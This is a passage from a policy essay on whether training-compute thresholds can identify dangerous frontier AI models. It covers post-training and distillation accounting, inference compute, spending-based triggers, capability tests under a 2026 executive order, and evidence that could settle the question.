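Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay, repeats the call for dynamic thresholds and warns that the current ones could divert safety staff from near-term harms. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

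### Progress beyond pre-training

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that almost every major law on frontier AI assumes that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. At the time, news reports said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of training text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models used around 15 trillion.

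If pre-training stopped producing worthwhile gains, he expects that many companies would reach the same limit, which he calls the "pretraining frontier". Chips would become easier to buy because the leading companies would need fewer for pre-training. Further progress would come from new methods that regulators could not easily observe. Regulating by compute would then no longer give governments a short list of companies to watch or a rough forecast of what their next models could do.

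Events since then have supported only part of this picture. Developers have gone back to larger runs, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra with around 10^27 operations. The estimated stock of text is large enough for runs of that size, which need only about a fifth of it at 20 tokens per parameter. But the frontier has become more crowded, as Caputo expected. Models from open-weight developers that appear to use far less compute now trail the best closed models by only a few months on short hacking tasks.

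Caputo thinks scaling might return in another form, such as longer reasoning or automated research. He also thinks governments will probably need broader compute governance, because using more compute is still a fairly reliable way to improve a model. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to measuring only pre-training compute than to measuring compute at all.

### Reinforcement learning

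Heim and Koessler would measure only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute, so including it would barely change the total. And many developers may fine-tune the same model, so having to measure its compute again each time would burden them all.

Large-scale reinforcement learning has weakened the argument from size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that industry observers put post-training at 10–20% of a model's total training compute, and that many expect the share to grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still puts fine-tuning at less than 1%. Both figures can be right, because adapting a finished model takes little compute even when its developer used a lot for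 reinforcement learning before release.

The table below shows how much pre-training compute brings a model to 10^26 operations if the law counts both stages, as California's does.

| Post-training share of total | Pre-training compute when the total reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 9 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 8 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^25 |

If post-training makes up 20% of total training compute, including it pushes a model over the 10^26 threshold only when pre-training used between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. This range is small compared with the errors in outside estimates of training compute, so leaving out post-training does not distort the count very much.

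The larger problem is that an operation used for reinforcement learning can improve a model more than one used for pre-training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to work through a problem before answering. It outperformed earlier models in mathematics and coding, and a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below 10^26. They cite a paper by Microsoft researchers that puts its size at about 100 billion parameters, a figure they warn may be wrong. A model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, roughly eleven times what leading models then used. Their conclusion is probably right even if o1-mini is several times larger than the paper says. Its improvements in mathematics and coding show that a compute threshold can miss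 an advance, but they are not in themselves a dangerous capability.

GPT-5 raises the same issue at the frontier, since OpenAI used post-training to make it more capable than GPT-4.5 without a large increase in total compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but its published estimates for the two models are too close and uncertain to confirm this. The size of the Astra run suggests that the pause in compute growth was temporary, as Epoch AI expected.

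### Inference compute

A reasoning model usually does better when it uses more compute to work on a problem, but this inference compute doesn't count toward its training total. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much inference compute as writing 1,000.

Estimates of this gain vary enormously. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a 2024 lecture in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, likened the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That is a developer's claim about its own method and should not determine a legal threshold. The 5- to 20-fold gain estimated for earlier techniques is far smaller, but even a tenfold gain would equal the difference between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

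A law cannot simply add inference compute to training compute, because users decide how much inference compute to use on each question. Caputo suggests that cloud companies could report inference workloads to the government when they exceed the model's training compute by a certain amount, unless the customer is trusted. But if 100 million people each used 5,000 tokens a day of Llama 3.1 405B, their ordinary conversations would match its training compute in about three months, so the rule would have to measure each customer's use separately to find a single dangerous project. Caputo acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than monitoring training, and that it would fail if dangerous work did not need an exceptional amount of compute.

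### Synthetic data and distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can inherit some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this as one way to keep a capable model below a threshold.

The training compute total for a distilled model depends heavily on which operations the law counts. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the total operations under three possible rules.

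| What the law counts | Total FLOP | Relative to the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | Below |
| Training the student and generating its data | 8.6 × 10^23 | Below |
| All of this, plus training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 | Above |

The last total is about 800 times the first. If the law leaves out the teacher's compute, it may miss a capable student, but counting the teacher's whole training run will cover every small model that learned from a large one, including simple spelling correctors.

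The EU recital that would count post-training also suggests counting synthetic data generation, which California's definition does not mention. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count teacher models, repeated computations and abandoned branches of a training run, because otherwise developers could leave out large parts of their work to stay below a threshold. It would exclude open resources. If that exclusion covered open-weight teachers, a developer could lower its official total by using someone else's published model as the teacher.

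Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how a regulator should count failed runs, how it should treat models that keep learning after release, and whether a small model should be covered because a covered large model designed its architecture. States might answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Most of these choices matter only for models near a threshold, but the rules for counting distillation and continual learning could change a model's total by orders of magnitude.

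### Does compute still identify the leading models?

Transformer argued that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so dangerous abilities would probably appear in them first. GPT-5 weakened the claim in 2025, when it performed about as well as Grok 4 with about an eighth of the estimated training compute.

Results for other models also count against the claim. Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 have similar scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but their estimated training compute differs by up to 120 times. The later release of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would explain only a small part of that gap. Most of it would remain even if the estimates were several times too high or too low.

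Two results support using training compute as the trigger. The Llama Team forecast a large model's test score from much smaller models, which shows that extra operations improve a model when the same developer uses similar methods. The two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had probably trained models with around 10^27 operations earlier in the year. Models trained with much less compute have followed the leaders but not overtaken them.

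Training compute therefore seems to be a better predictor of which developers will reach a new ability first than of who can match it a few months later. That makes it useful for early warning but unreliable as proof that smaller models are safe. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of a rich developer's other advantages, such as experienced researchers, proprietary data and money for experiments. If those explain much of the lead, a regulator might do better to base the trigger on the developer instead of on compute.

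### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing advanced general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

They think these firms are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve each drug individually because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as whole companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, overlook an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or use a model internally in ways that create new risks. Many small models working together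 might also be as dangerous as one large model. Rules about individual large models would miss some of these risks.

Regulating companies also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to new tools. Under an entity-based law, a company could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of its systems, and report separately when it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially.

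This trigger would have worked better than 10^26 in mid-2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost certainly spending more than $1 billion a year, so the sample clause would have covered Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 regardless of their training compute.

The clause would be bad at catching small developers. At the rental prices used earlier, the 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 would cost $5–8 million, so a company could train more than 100 such models in a year for less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread far behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. A compute threshold of 10^26 has the same gap, so only a much lower one would do better than the clause.

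Spending is also harder to define than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Google, for example, would have to decide which engineers and data centres count as part of general-purpose AI research. These decisions matter little for a company that spends many times the threshold, but one near it could stay below by reclassifying costs or dividing them among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

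A law can also use a large model to identify a developer and then regulate its wider conduct. California does this when it requires large frontier developers to assess risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this combination a possible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute trigger.

Some proposals in 2026 also drew on financial regulation. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Google proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a comparable regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Any of these bodies would need a rule for deciding which developers to oversee.

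Changing the trigger from models to companies does not answer Ben Horowitz's objection about a cure for cancer, since beneficial research can also cost $1 billion. How strong his objection is depends on whether the law forbids work at that scale or only requires tests and reports, not on the trigger.

### Executive Order 14409 and capability tests

A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 takes this approach for cyberattacks. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other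 officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity, decides whether a model meets that standard.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
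- They can work with the government to choose partners who will get early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

This trigger avoids most of the counting problems. A distilled model can qualify as easily as a large one, and testers can allow a model to reason for as long as an attacker would. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the government's judgment, and a developer cannot calculate beforehand whether its model will qualify. The designation covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that basis.

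The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. It identifies three possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

The administration has also acted outside the voluntary framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that in June the administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. Officials can evidently respond to a capability without a compute threshold, but they intervened after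 the developers had built the models, when a thief could already have stolen the weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capabilities are hardest to determine during training, which is when some of the most worrying properties would emerge. They also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can manipulate a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, whereas using less compute with the same methods makes it weaker. Tests by government experts would reduce both problems, but only if developers had to give them access.

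### Comparing the triggers

The table compares the main options.

| Trigger | When it can be measured | Who can verify it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Cloud and data-centre companies | Gains from post-training, distillation and inference |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Testers with access to the model | Abilities nobody tests for; models withheld from testers |
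| AI research spending | Before training, from budgets | Financial auditors | Dangerous models from small developers |
| Revenue | After the company has sales | Financial auditors | Well-funded laboratories without products |
| Number of users | After release | Auditors with access to the company's records | Internal models; open-weight copies; dangerous models with few users |
| Index of several measures | After training, if it includes tests | Depends on the measures | Danger below the chosen percentile |

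Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute, which adjusts training compute for the efficiency of a developer's methods. If a new method makes each operation three times as productive, 10^26 operations count as 3 × 10^26. They think effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. A regulator would have to know how much each method improved the model, and developers may treat that information as a trade secret.

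The number of users is a better guide to how much damage a fault in a model could do than to whether the model can help make a weapon, for which it is a poor guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and public agencies rely on. An attacker who manipulated it could disrupt many services at once, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining compute with the number of users to find the most widely used models, and with capability tests to find the most capable ones.

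If a developer must meet both a compute test and a spending test, as with the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act, the law covers fewer companies than either test would alone. If meeting either test is enough, the law covers more companies, including some that one test alone would miss. The EU's rule for systemic risk is closer to this second design, because a model can qualify through its compute or through a decision by the Commission.

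An "either" rule handles the critics' examples better. A spending test would have covered GPT-5, and a power to designate individual models could cover a dangerous open-weight model from a small company. But the law would be broader and less predictable. Developers below the numerical thresholds would not know whether officials might designate their models, and officials would need the expertise to make good decisions.

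### What evidence would defeat the case for a compute filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a first filter only has to be easy to apply at an early stage, since later tests determine which safeguards a model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, accepts that thresholds are imprecise but defends them as a simple way to pick out potentially dangerous models for closer attention.

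This reply deals with harmless large models better than with dangerous small ones, which never reach the later tests. The defence therefore needs evidence that few dangerous models fall below the threshold. It also needs evidence that compute works better than other measures that are easy to apply early, such as spending. Showing that capability tests come too late is not enough, because that doesn't rule out using spending instead.

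A regulator could compare compute and spending triggers directly by testing all the models released in a year for dangerous capabilities and checking which ones each trigger would have selected beforehand. If a spending test found more of the dangerous models without selecting more harmless ones, the case for using compute as the main filter would fail. The precautions of mid-2025 support a spending test, but they involve only three systems and two companies, and do not prove that any of the three systems was dangerous. The comparison would also have to include small developers, for which a spending test is weakest.

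Another test would compare models from the same developer and period. If models trained with ten times as much compute were no longer clearly more capable, regulators would have little reason to count operations at all. If they were still clearly more capable, the success of small models from other companies would mainly show that methods differ. Regulators could then keep compute as one measure and adjust it for better methods where possible. Researchers can do little of this testing today because most leading developers do not publish their training compute.

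The filter would also lose its main advantage if developers could no longer predict compute before training. They can easily predict it for pre-training because they choose the model's size and the amount of data. Reinforcement learning may continue for as long as it improves the model, and a model that learns from its users may never have a final total. If developers' forecasts were regularly wrong by a factor of ten, regulators could not reliably use a threshold to identify in advance which models to watch. Regulators could check the accuracy of forecasts by requiring one before each large run and comparing it with the final count.

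Developers might also use less compute to avoid regulation. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds add to the existing incentives to do so. The added incentive is probably small compared with the money saved, since a run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million and most current American duties above that level are disclosure requirements. It would grow if the law required costly audits or could block a release. A few new models with reported totals just below the threshold could be a coincidence. If many appeared there only after stricter duties took effect, regulators would have good reason to suspect that developers were designing around the threshold, and strong evidence that the law had changed the totals more than the risks.
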